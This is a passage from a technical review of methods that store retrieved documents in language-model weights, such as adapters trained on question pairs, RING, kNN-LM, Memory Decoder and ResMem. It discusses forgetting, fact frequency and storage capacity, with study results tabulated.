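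The scoring rule also favored the adapter, which had learned to answer in the same short style as the references. The rule counted an answer as correct if either the answer or the reference contained the other, or if the two shared enough words. The base model had not learned that style, and it scored only 65.6% with the right passage in its input. Requiring an exact match lowered scores on saved answers by 11 to 14 points, which would leave the best adapter at a little over 70% on the measure that the PAQ study used. Recall was 30 points higher for one-word answers than for answers of 13 words or more under the original rule, and 47 points higher under exact match.

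Recall fell as the collection grew, and larger adapters won back part of the loss:

| Documents | Adapter weights (millions) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 103 | 84.2 |
| 25 | 103 | 71.1 |
| 50 | 103 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 206 | 64.0 |
| 99 | 206 | 55.2 |
| 99 | 413 | 61.6 |
| 99, with older answers shortened | 413 | 68.4 |

The number of training steps rose in proportion to the number of documents (800 to 860 per document), so shorter training does not explain the fall. Figuerola Hurtado attributes the fall to a lack of capacity, but even the smallest adapter in the table had tens of thousands of weights for every fact in the 50 documents, so how well training used those weights must matter too. The 413-million-weight adapter at first scored 46.7%, worse than an adapter half its size, and reached 61.6% only after Figuerola Hurtado halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each training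 step. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Facts that no question asks about

Much of a collection can drop out before it reaches the training pairs. Kou and colleagues recorded these losses for Common Corpus, a collection they used in addition to the Chinese documents described earlier. They started with 4,001 documents, and a filter discarded nearly half. A language model wrote 77,224 questions about the rest, of which 37,397 passed a check that they made sense on their own. The model then wrote answers, and another filter removed the poor ones. This left 16,674 pairs, of which the experiment used 15,008. That is about three pairs for each passage that survived, and most passages state more than three facts.

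Kou and colleagues trained student models on 14,258 of these pairs and tested them on the other 750. Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 11.2% to 35.5%, and Qwen3-4B's from 34.3% to 42.4%. These scores don't measure how many trained facts the students recalled, because a held-out question may ask for something that no training pair contained. The students could still get such a question right by using what they knew before this training, by drawing on a related pair, or by learning what sort of answer the judges accepted.

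Their method, IAR (Inject, Align, Recover), is meant to close this gap. The student first learns to write out the documents, for instance by continuing one from its opening or rebuilding one from an outline. It then trains on the question-and-answer pairs. Finally, the researchers merge its weights with the original model's to restore general abilities that the training damaged. Qwen3-4B reached 50.5% with this method.

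Some of that gain could come from longer training alone, so Kou and colleagues trained other students only on the pairs, for as many tokens as the first two stages of IAR use.

| Student and collection | Pairs only, 3 passes (%) | Pairs only, same number of tokens (%) | IAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Common Corpus | 35.5 | 40.4 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Common Corpus | 42.4 | 46.8 | 50.5 |
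| Llama-3.2-3B, Chinese | 53.0 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Chinese | 75.1 | 72.2 | 76.3 |

IAR scored 2 to 4 points higher in three of the four cases. This modest gain supports the idea that questions leave out useful material. In the fourth case, Llama on Common Corpus, training on the same questions again helped more than training on the documents.

A developer can also try to write better questions. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) have a language model ask about what a passage implies as well as what it states, and then combine related facts into longer questions. The model rewrites or discards questions that make no sense without the passage, such as "What did they propose?". It also writes questions that describe a person or thing and ask for the name, and others that draw on several documents. These steps cover more facts, but the training data still leaves out any fact that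 the model doesn't ask about.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, put the documents into the weights directly, on a much larger scale. They collected about 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025, after their Qwen3 models' training data ended, and translated them into English. The collection came to 342 million tokens, and they tested closed-book students on 10,000 questions about it.

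In RING, a copy of part of the network learns to reproduce the articles while the original part stays fixed. The student then learns to write out the passage it needs from memory before answering. Reinforcement learning improves this process by rewarding the student for recalling the right passage and for answering correctly. The articles behind the test questions appeared only in the first stage, so no training question covered them.

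| Method (English test) | 8-billion-parameter model (%) | 14-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| LoRA adapter | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| RING | 35.1 | 41.2 |
| Best system with a search engine | 39.5 | 38.3 |

RING shows that a student can answer questions about facts that no training question covered, if it was also trained on the documents themselves. It also shows that a student can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 28.4% without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added nearly 7 points without using the test articles, so it must have helped the student recall facts it had already stored. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect where the student predicted the text of the articles well. It answered only about 20% of those questions correctly before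 reinforcement learning, and more than 32% afterwards.

### How later training overwrites stored facts

In the PAQ study, the model forgot some newer facts after a final round of training on 79,000 familiar questions. Other experiments, which used ordinary fine-tuning on facts without a retrieving teacher, show that the losses can be far worse.

In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained models on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until they could state all of them. The facts were trivia answers, details about obscure people and things, or random eight-character codes. They then trained the same models on something else and tested them on the facts again.

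| Facts learned first | After training on other facts, average (%) | After training on LAMA facts (%) | After training on chat, code or mathematics, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 39.8 | 4.3 | 57.9 |
| Obscure subjects (PopQA) | 47.0 | 7.7 | 58.4 |
| Random codes | 13.5 | 2.1 | 38.9 |

Training on new facts did more damage on average than training on other material, but the damage varied widely between datasets. The models could state only 9.4% of the trivia after training on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 87.6% after training on those in MATH.

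Chen and colleagues explain forgetting through the slopes of the two losses. If one training step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss on the new data, the loss on the old facts changes by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$$

where each $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is a list of slopes, one for each weight. When the two lists point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the old loss rises. The formula is only a guide. After a model has learned the old facts perfectly, the slope of their loss is close to zero, and most of the damage must come from effects that a first-order approximation leaves out.

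The usual remedy is to keep some old facts in the later training. Mixing in 10% of them raised accuracy from 40.1% to 83.9% when the later data was not about facts. Most of the facts that survived were not in that 10%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had kept the associations but could not retrieve them. But the mixing happened during the later training, so it may have prevented the associations from being lost rather than making them retrievable again.

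When the later data also consisted of facts, repeating old facts helped less. Unrelated text worked better for the random codes. Adding random words to the first stage of training and general text to the second raised recall of the codes from 13.5% to 53.2%, compared with 41.6% for repeating a tenth of the codes.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, offer more direct evidence that a model can retain some trace of a fact it has forgotten. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating one sentence, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples of each fact.

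The experiments also included distillation from a teacher that had the fact in its input, which is closer to how a retrieval-augmented teacher works. When the teacher wrote the training answers, the student later answered 13% of the questions. When the student wrote them and the teacher supplied the probabilities, the student answered 27% or 31%, depending on the form of the KL divergence. Ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples did better than all three, even though they also used the varied prompts.

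A further experiment varied the form of the earlier and later training separately. After training on ten more facts, the model correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about an earlier fact if the later facts came as varied examples, and 8% to 9% if they came as repeated sentences. The form in which it had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. One reason for the gap may be that training on a single repeated sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied text, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this.

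In 54 cases, the model had learned a fact from a repeated sentence but could no longer answer any question about it. The sentence had typically kept 69% of the log-probability it gained in training, and most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. Much of the old fact was apparently still in the weights, with a newer one interfering with recall. However, the study did not show that the right answers could be recovered, and the model's score on a small set of general questions also fell from 81% to 62%, even with varied examples, so general damage to the model may have contributed to the failures.

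The same problem appears with real documents. When Xu and colleagues added their news articles in batches, the scores of fully fine-tuned models fell from about 27% to about 12% after 100,000 articles, while RING stayed above 30%. If a developer distils new documents into the same student every month, a single test straight after training is a poor guide to what the student will still know by the end of the year.

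### What accounts for the spread

Much of the gap between the small adapter's 84.2% and BART's 9.4% comes from differences between the tests. The adapter answered questions about facts that were certainly in its training data, each in eight wordings, under a generous scoring rule. BART answered questions from real users, many of them about facts that PAQ may not have contained. Where the lookup system shows that PAQ did contain the answer, BART did much better, perhaps getting around half right. With exact match for both, the comparison is closer to 70% against 50%, though the 50% is a rough estimate.

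The size of the collection still matters. The clearest evidence is that the adapter's score fell from 71.1% to 50.0% when the number of documents doubled, with the same number of weights and the same training per document. BART's score on repeated questions also fell after PAQ was added to the mixture, which suggests the same effect.

A larger student recalls more of its training pairs, as Kharitonov and colleagues found, but a higher final score often reflects what it knew already. T5-11B, a model 27 times the size of BART, scored 22.2% and 9.4% on the two groups of new questions without any help from PAQ, almost exactly what BART scored with it. On Common Corpus, the largest of four Qwen3 models finished 14 points above the smallest, and 13 of those points were there before training:

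| Qwen3 model | Before training (%) | After training on pairs (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 34.3 | 42.4 | 8.1 |
| 8B | 38.5 | 48.7 | 10.2 |
| 14B | 40.4 | 54.8 | 14.4 |
| 32B | 47.2 | 56.4 | 9.2 |

More passes over the same pairs have an uneven effect. In Kou and colleagues' experiments, going from 3 passes to between 11 and 21 raised scores on Common Corpus by 4 to 5 points. On the Chinese documents, it did not improve Llama's score and lowered Qwen3-4B's by nearly 3 points. Even after 70 passes, BART still missed many of the facts it was trained on. Each pass repeats every pair equally, so these results are little evidence of what happens when some facts come up more often than others.

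The format of the answers made the largest difference in the adapter study, at almost 29 points, but that figure includes the effect of dropping hard questions. In the later experiment with 99 documents, Figuerola Hurtado rewrote the pairs for the older 51, mainly to shorten the answers, and gained about 7 points. This is probably the better guide to the effect of format. Shortening the answers is also the easiest of these changes to make, since the developer only has to ask the teacher for a name or a date instead of a sentence.

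## Small memory networks trained to imitate a retriever

A student trained on question-and-answer pairs gets no training on facts that no question covers. A teacher can avoid this gap by supplying a probability distribution for every token of a corpus. Several recent methods train a separate network, called a *memory*, on these distributions and attach it to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The base model and its memory together form the closed-book student.

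In the earlier methods, the teacher is a retriever that looks up similar contexts and counts which tokens followed them, without a model reading any documents. ResMem, a method from 2026, uses a teacher model that reads retrieved documents.

### Predicting a token from similar contexts

The lookup method comes from Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*. They called it kNN-LM, where kNN stands for "k nearest neighbours". It works as follows:

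1. A language model reads a corpus. At each position, the system saves the vector (list of numbers) that the model computes for the text so far, along with the token that came next.
2. When the model has to continue a new text, it computes the same kind of vector, and the system finds the *k* saved vectors closest to it.
3. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that followed it, and closer neighbours get more weight.
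4. The system mixes the result of the vote with the model's own prediction.

For a context $c$ and a possible next token $y$, the vote and the mixture are

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{i \in N,\, v_i = y} e^{-d(k_i, f(c))/\tau}}{\sum_{i \in N} e^{-d(k_i, f(c))/\tau}} \qquad\quad p(y \mid c) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid c) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid c)$$

where $N$ is the set of neighbours, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are a saved vector and its token, $f(c)$ is the new vector, $d$ is a distance and $\tau$ is a temperature.

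Suppose the new text reads "Peru's president, Martín". The nearest saved contexts may all be about the same man and have "Vizcarra" as the next token. The vote then goes almost entirely to that name, even if the base model gives it a low probability.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested this on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The lookup reduced perplexity by 2.9 points to 15.79 without further training, and helped particularly with rare patterns such as facts.

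The drawback is that the system has to save a vector for every token. WikiText-103 needs nearly 500 gigabytes even with the smallest GPT-2 model, and a corpus of 5 billion tokens needs about 40 terabytes.

### Learning the neighbours' votes

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, replaced the lookup with a small language model that learns to predict its result. They first ran the neighbour search for every position in the corpus, leaving out the saved copy of the position itself, and stored the votes. They then trained the memory with the loss

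$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{kNN}} \,\|\, p_{\text{Mem}}\right) - (1-\beta)\log p_{\text{Mem}}(y)$$

where $y$ is the token that actually came next and $\beta$ was 0.5. The first term is the forward KL divergence used in ordinary distillation, with the neighbours as teacher. The second is ordinary language-model training on the corpus. At test time, the memory's prediction replaces $p_{\text{kNN}}$ in the mixture, so the system no longer needs the saved vectors.

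The perplexities below are for WikiText-103. The memory and the small model in the third row both have 124 million parameters.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.89 | 14.39 |
| Base model mixed with neighbour lookup | 15.62 | 11.30 |
| Base model mixed with a small model trained only on the text | 15.95 | 12.30 |
| Base model mixed with Memory Decoder | 13.36 | 10.93 |
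| Base model with all its weights trained on the text | 14.76 | 10.16 |

The memory did better than the small model trained only on the text, so it learned something from the neighbours' votes that next-token training did not provide. It also did better than the lookup it was imitating. For the largest GPT-2 model, though, training all the weights on the text worked best.

*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same loss as Memory Decoder but a different network. The network takes a single vector from inside the base model, instead of the text, and passes it through a stack of simple layers with no attention. This makes it fast but ties it to one base model, whereas a Memory Decoder works with any model that uses the same tokens.

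Both papers give examples of the probabilities assigned to rare names and dates:

| Next token | Base model (%) | Neighbour lookup (%) | Memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jacobi", after "actors Mark Strong and Derek" | 0.12 | 9.39 | 68.94 |
| "1906", after "The launch of HMS Dreadnought in" | 1.57 | 40.62 | 98.65 |
| "Bradley", after "Brigadier General Joseph S." | 1 | 74 | 75 |
| "Mexico", after "The song reached number ten in" | 1 | 7 | 45 |

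The first two rows are from Memory Decoder and the last two from MLP Memory. The memories also stayed close to the base model on common words, where the lookup often did badly. For example, in the phrase "guest-starring role on" a television series, the base model gave "on" a probability of 45.5%, the lookup 8.1% and Memory Decoder 40.1%.

These are selected examples, not averages, and they test something easier than answering a question. A model that completes "Derek" with "Jacobi" may still fail to name Jacobi when asked who starred alongside Mark Strong. If the sentences were in the training text, the second term of the loss could also have taught the memory these tokens directly, which would help explain why the memory beat the lookup.

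Wei and colleagues tested question answering by training a memory network of about a billion parameters on Wikipedia and attaching it to Mistral-7B. The memory raised Mistral's score on Natural Questions from 20.63% to 25.20%, and its mean over five question sets from 32.12% to 36.06%. Training all of Mistral's weights on the same articles instead lowered the mean to 30.53%, which they think is probably due to forgetting.

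The live neighbour lookup raised the mean to only 32.57%, so the memory gained almost nine times as much as the method it was imitating. Imitation alone can't explain the larger gain. One likely reason is that the mixing weight was fixed at 0.1 for the lookup but tuned on each task for the memory. Another is that the memory also trained on the text itself.

### Memories as large as the base model

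In *Memory Decoder at Scale* (July 2026), Wei, Cao and colleagues trained memories with up to 6.9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. To search for neighbours in a corpus of 207 billion tokens, they compressed each saved vector from 4,096 numbers to 256 and divided the index among many processors.

The main result is that a small model with a large memory can match a much larger model. Pythia-410M averaged 29.86 on 17 tests by itself and 37.34 with a 6.9-billion-parameter memory. Together, the model and memory scored slightly higher than Pythia-12B, which averaged 37.24, and had 39% fewer parameters.

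However, this memory is a complete language model. It started from the weights of Pythia-6.9B, which scores 36.30, and then trained on another 300 billion tokens. The fairer comparison may therefore be between 36.30 and 37.34. The memory also accounts for the largest improvement on a factual test, which was on TriviaQA. A 2.8-billion-parameter model went from 8.30% to 17.11% with a memory of equal size, but the memory's weight in that mixture was 1.00, so the base model contributed nothing to the final probabilities.

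A memory of equal size produced smaller gains on the other factual tests, with scores rising by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points on Natural Questions and by 1.1 to 1.4 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. Training the smallest memory for 5 passes through the corpus instead of 1.5 raised its average on the knowledge tests only from 13.99 to 14.17.

A separate experiment with specialised memories shows more clearly what the neighbours' votes add. Wei and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same biology or law texts with the same amount of computation. Both copies learned the text, but only one also learned the neighbours' votes. The researchers then mixed each copy with the same base model.

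| Module attached to Qwen3-1.7B | Biology score | Law score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.39 | 26.86 |
| Trained on the text only | 13.00 | 29.10 |
| Trained on the neighbours' votes and the text | 23.21 | 30.78 |

The votes helped on both tests, but some of the benefit may be due to the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, that produced them. The large gain in biology is also weak evidence about stored facts, because the memory trained on material from the same collection as the test, and many of the tasks require judging a property of a new molecule, such as a protein's stability.

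The memory also reproduced more of its training text. Given the start of a training answer about an enzyme, it wrote the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of 1,024 cases, compared with 42.4% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. This gap too may overstate the difference in factual recall. In one printed example, the ordinary model gave the right enzyme number and failed only because it left out the stock phrase that followed.

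On the biology text, the memory's most probable token matched the neighbours' most probable token at 86.6% of positions. The match rate was 99.5% where all the neighbours gave the same token and 68.5% where they differed. The memory therefore imitates its teacher well, at least on text with many repeated phrases, so the small gains on factual questions must have some other cause.

### ResMem learns from a model that reads passages

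*From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this approach and presents a method, ResMem, that addresses both. The neighbours' votes come from a lookup rather than from a model that has read relevant text. The memory is also trained separately and combined with the base model only at test time, so it cannot learn where the base model is already right.

The teacher and the base model are the same frozen copy of Mistral-7B. For each stretch of Wikipedia text, related passages are fetched with BM25, a search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. The model reads these passages and then the text, and its 64 most probable next tokens at each position are saved. This avoids the large store of vectors that the neighbour method needs. On about 1/64 of Wikipedia, the training files took up 32 gibibytes, compared with 602 for the neighbour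 method.

The student reads the same text without the passages. At position $t$, the frozen model produces its usual logits $z_t$, and a memory with 1.54 billion parameters produces a correction $s_t$, with one number for each token in the vocabulary. The student's prediction during training is

$$q_t = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t + s_t)$$

and the loss, averaged over positions, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{T,t} \,\|\, q_t\right) - (1-\alpha)\log q_t(y_t)$$

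where $p_{T,t}$ is the teacher's saved distribution and $y_t$ is the actual next token. Only the memory's weights change. As in ordinary distillation, the slope for each logit is the student's probability minus the target's. The target here mixes the teacher's distribution, with weight $\alpha$, and the actual next token, with weight $1-\alpha$. If the base model already predicts the target, the slope is zero and the memory has nothing to learn there. If the target gives a token three times the base model's probability, the memory learns to raise that token's logit by about ln 3, or 1.1.

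At test time, a number $\gamma$ sets how much of the correction to apply:

$$z_{\text{final},t} = z_t + \gamma\, s_t$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the student is the base model. Han and colleagues trained the memory in one pass through English Wikipedia, chose $\gamma$ on validation questions and tested the student on 38,627 other questions. The table gives exact match in per cent. In the live search column, the same Mistral model answers with five BM25 passages in its input.

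| Questions | Base model | Live search | MLP Memory | ResMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 18.31 | 15.87 | 18.59 | 18.98 |
| WebQuestions | 16.88 | 7.48 | 17.37 | 17.32 |
| TriviaQA | 54.71 | 50.28 | 55.26 | 55.55 |
| PopQA | 22.01 | 22.65 | 22.38 | 22.85 |
| HotpotQA | 17.64 | 18.51 | 18.30 | 19.03 |

ResMem raised mean exact match over the five sets from 25.91% to 26.74%. Mean F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, rose from 32.83% to 34.48%. The gains were largest on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. Exact match rose there by 1.39 points and F1 by 2.82, compared with 0.84 and 1.75 on PopQA.

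As with PAQ, the net gain includes changes in both directions. With one value of $\gamma$ for all questions, ResMem corrected 704 of the base model's roughly 27,000 wrong answers (about 2.6%) and spoiled 381 of its roughly 11,600 correct ones (about 3.3%), so accuracy rose only because the base model had more wrong answers to correct.

### Why neighbour targets break more correct answers

Han and colleagues also trained the two older kinds of memory, MLP Memory and Memory Decoder, on the neighbours' votes, again for one pass. MLP Memory corrected 633 wrong answers but turned 482 correct ones wrong. Memory Decoder corrected 124 and turned 138 wrong, so it did slightly worse than no memory. More than half of ResMem's lead over MLP Memory came from turning 101 fewer correct answers wrong.

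The targets differ mainly in how confident they are. The neighbours' votes gave a single token at least 95% of the probability at 87% of positions. The teacher that read passages did so at 24% of positions, and the base model without passages at 22%. The votes are this sharp because only a limited number of neighbours vote, and the closest ones dominate. The votes often favour one continuation even where several are plausible, and a memory trained to match them learns the same overconfidence.

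Suppose the base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 and a wrong answer 0.20, and the memory has a weight of 0.3 in the mixture. The table shows two memories that give the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, one of them by a wide margin.

| Memory's probabilities (right, wrong) | Mixed probability of the right answer | Mixed probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
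| 0.01, 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.30, 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

Unlike the milder memory, the overconfident one changes the student's answer. A more confident memory could correct more errors when it is right, but its confidence does not reliably indicate whether it is right.

ResMem's formula gives some further protection because it compares ratios of probabilities instead of differences. If the memory has learned its target perfectly, the correction replaces the base model's preferred token only when

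$$\gamma\, m_T > (1-\gamma)\, m_B$$

where $m_B$ is the logarithm of the ratio by which the base model prefers its own token, and $m_T$ is the same quantity for the target's preference for the other. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the value used for the count above, a base model that prefers its token by 10 to 1 changes its answer only if the target prefers the other by more than about 215 to 1. This protects correct answers, but it also makes confident errors hard to repair.

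To separate the effect of the formula from that of the teacher, Han and colleagues trained both designs on targets from the teacher that read passages, using much less text. The memory that learned corrections preserved more of the base model's correct answers than the memory that trained alone (96.1% versus 94.1%), but repaired fewer of its errors (1.5% versus 2.3%). The extra repairs in the full comparison therefore probably came from the better teacher.

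Good corrections are hard to tell from bad ones while the student is answering. ResMem changed the most probable token at 4.2% of the steps in its answers. A classifier trained to block the harmful changes rejected nearly half of them, but raised mean exact match by only 0.07 points.

### Why one pass through Wikipedia taught so little

ResMem probably learned fewer new facts than the 704 repaired answers suggest, because a student can also gain an exact match by rewording an answer it already knew. An ordinary LoRA adapter raised F1 on HotpotQA by 1.85 points while exact match stayed the same, which looks more like a change in wording than new knowledge. The smaller experiment above also suggests this. Its memory trained on only about a million token positions, too few to cover many of the answers, yet it produced a quarter of ResMem's full gain in mean F1.

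Part of the explanation is that the base model had probably read Wikipedia already. If so, the facts it still lacked were mostly ones it had failed to learn in its original training, and one more pass adds only a few exposures to each. More passes may help. Wei and colleagues, who trained MLP Memory for five passes, reported a gain of 4.57 points on Natural Questions with the same Mistral model, compared with 0.28 in the one-pass run by Han and colleagues. But the two tests differed, since the base model scored 29.28% on WebQuestions in one and 16.88% in the other. Longer training also helped only a little in the 2026 scaling study, which suggests that repetition alone is not enough.

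Another part is the teacher, because live search itself lowered average exact match from 29.97% to 24.54% on the first three question sets in the table. Some of that fall comes from longer answers, since exact match penalises extra words and the model with passages could write up to 64 tokens, while the others could write only 12. The passages did make the reference answers to these questions more probable, lowering perplexity from 11.11 to 10.02, but on PopQA perplexity rose slightly, from 11.96 to 12.29.

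These figures describe the teacher only indirectly, since in training it predicted Wikipedia text rather than answering questions. But the passages seem to have made little difference to its confidence there too, as the average probability of its first choice was 0.60 with passages and 0.59 without. If documents barely change the teacher's predictions, the student can't learn much from them. HotpotQA fits this explanation, since live search raised F1 most there (from 23.47% to 26.27%) and ResMem also made its largest gain there, reaching 26.29%.

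A better search system might make a stronger teacher, but not for every kind of question. When Wei and colleagues gave Mistral-7B passages from a retriever that compares meanings instead of words, its score rose by 8.8 points on HotpotQA but fell by 4.4 on WebQuestions and 3.4 on TriviaQA.

The memory may also have stored facts that it did not produce in response to the questions. It was trained on Wikipedia sentences, and a question gives it a different context from the one in which it learned the fact. It reads only one vector from the base model and can change only the final logits, so it cannot help with intermediate steps, a limit that Han and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests, MLP Memory predicted unseen Wikipedia text better than ResMem did (a perplexity of 7.44 against 8.66) but answered fewer questions correctly, so a memory's fit to the corpus is a poor measure of how many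 facts it can produce when asked.

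## How frequency and repetition decide which facts stick

In one pass through Wikipedia, a student is trained on some facts thousands of times and on others only once. A teacher's answers are also uneven if the questions come from real users, who ask about a few subjects far more than the rest. How often a fact appears strongly affects whether a student keeps it, but researchers measure frequency in different ways, and the measures can disagree.

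### Three frequencies

*Pretraining frequency* is how often a fact occurred in the text the student trained on before distillation. It largely determines the closed-book baseline. *Retrieval frequency* is how often the search system returns a passage containing the fact for the questions the developer asks. *Training frequency* is how many times the student is exposed to the fact in its training answers.

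A part number in a new company catalogue has a pretraining frequency of zero, but if the teacher states it in 50 answers, its training frequency is 50. Facts in a passage that the search returns for hundreds of questions can still have a training frequency of zero if no answer mentions them.

Suppose a developer collects 3,000 questions asking who holds one of 500 public offices. In a survey, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe facts in web text as roughly following a power law, with a few very common facts and many rare ones. If questions follow a similar pattern, the office at popularity rank $r$ might get

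$$\frac{3000}{6.79\, r}$$

questions, where 6.79 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500. Suppose also that the search finds the right passage 80% of the time and that the teacher then answers correctly.

| Popularity rank | Questions | Exposures in one pass | Exposures in three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 442 | 353 | 1,060 |
| 10 | 44 | 35 | 106 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 or 4 | about 11 |
| 442 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 3 |

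The 17 most popular offices account for half the questions, while about 200 offices get one question each. The search fails for about 40 of those 200, and the student then gets a correct answer only if the teacher already knew it. The search also fails for about 88 questions about the top office, but correct answers about that office far outnumber the failures.

More passes over the training data multiply every count by the same number, so the distribution stays as uneven as before. The developer could even it out by asking six questions about each office.

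### How many exposures a fact needs

The clearest evidence comes from models trained on text without a teacher or retrieval. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

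People who had the background text in front of them did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, most of which the model had already answered wrongly.

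These document counts overstate how many times the model was exposed to a fact. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so 10,000 documents may amount to three or four thousand exposures.

Later work found a similar pattern with finer counts. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that name both parts of a fact. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 26% to 33% for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79% to 89% for the others. For $x$ sentences, they fitted the curve

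$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the model. At 0.12, the best value, each tenfold increase in frequency removes about a quarter of the remaining errors. The curve is too pessimistic about very common facts. It gives 78% at 100,000 sentences, while the same model scored 85% on all facts above 1,024.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided the counting problem by inventing facts, for example that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They inserted these into the pretraining text of 360-million-parameter models a chosen number of times, in varied wordings. Accuracy on four-option questions rose from about 34% to 96%, with most of the rise in the first 300 exposures and little change after around 1,000 exposures. Choosing from four options is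 easier than stating an answer, so a student tested with the question alone might need more exposures.

Gaber and colleagues also found that exposures to a fact in one language barely helped when they tested a model in another. In a model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language counted about 1% as much as one in the test language. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it counted about 6% as much. If the same holds in distillation, a teacher should answer in the language people will use to question the student.

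### Storage per parameter

A student can also run out of room. To measure how much a model can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They computed the number of bits of knowledge per parameter as

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \left(N_0 / e^{p_1}\right) + N \log_2 \left(S_0 / e^{p_2}\right)}{P}$$

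where $N$ is the number of people, $P$ is the number of parameters, $N_0$ is the number of possible names and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure how badly the model predicts the names and the details. A model that predicts every detail perfectly has $p_2 = 0$ and gets credit for $\log_2 S_0$, or 47.6 bits, per person. A model that can only guess has $p_2 = \ln S_0$ and gets none.

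The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and about 1 bit after 100. Not counting names, a model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of about 4 million people after 1,000 exposures and 2 million after 100. These limits apply to models given more facts than they can hold. Models with spare capacity learned nearly all their facts, even from 100 exposures.

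*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, from work that separated memorisation from generalisation. Either figure suggests that many distilled students have plenty of storage capacity. Figuerola Hurtado's adapters, for example, had tens of thousands of weights per fact, while a typical fact needs a few dozen bits.

The surrounding training text can also make rare facts harder to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was "junk" from which the model had little to gain, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. With a special token before the useful text, capacity at 100 exposures fell by only a factor of 2. A long list of answers that each occur once may similarly interfere with learning moderately frequent facts, though concise answers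 contain much less filler than web text.

The largest current models have far less trouble with obscure facts than the older results suggest. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well, an estimate that now looks much too high. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 1,094 questions based on web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. The three strongest models failed on only 2% to 3% of the questions.

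Models small enough to be typical students did much worse. Qwen3.5-9B failed on 42% of the questions and Qwen3.5-2B on 81%. Their failure rates on rare facts may be even higher, because one of the questions is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which appears on many other pages.

Each question had at least two conflicting documented answers, and the best model gave all of them only 52% of the time. Models tended to leave out the answer with fewer supporting documents. A student model may likewise lose the less common version of a fact if its teacher usually retrieves one version and only occasionally another.

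### Forgetting between exposures

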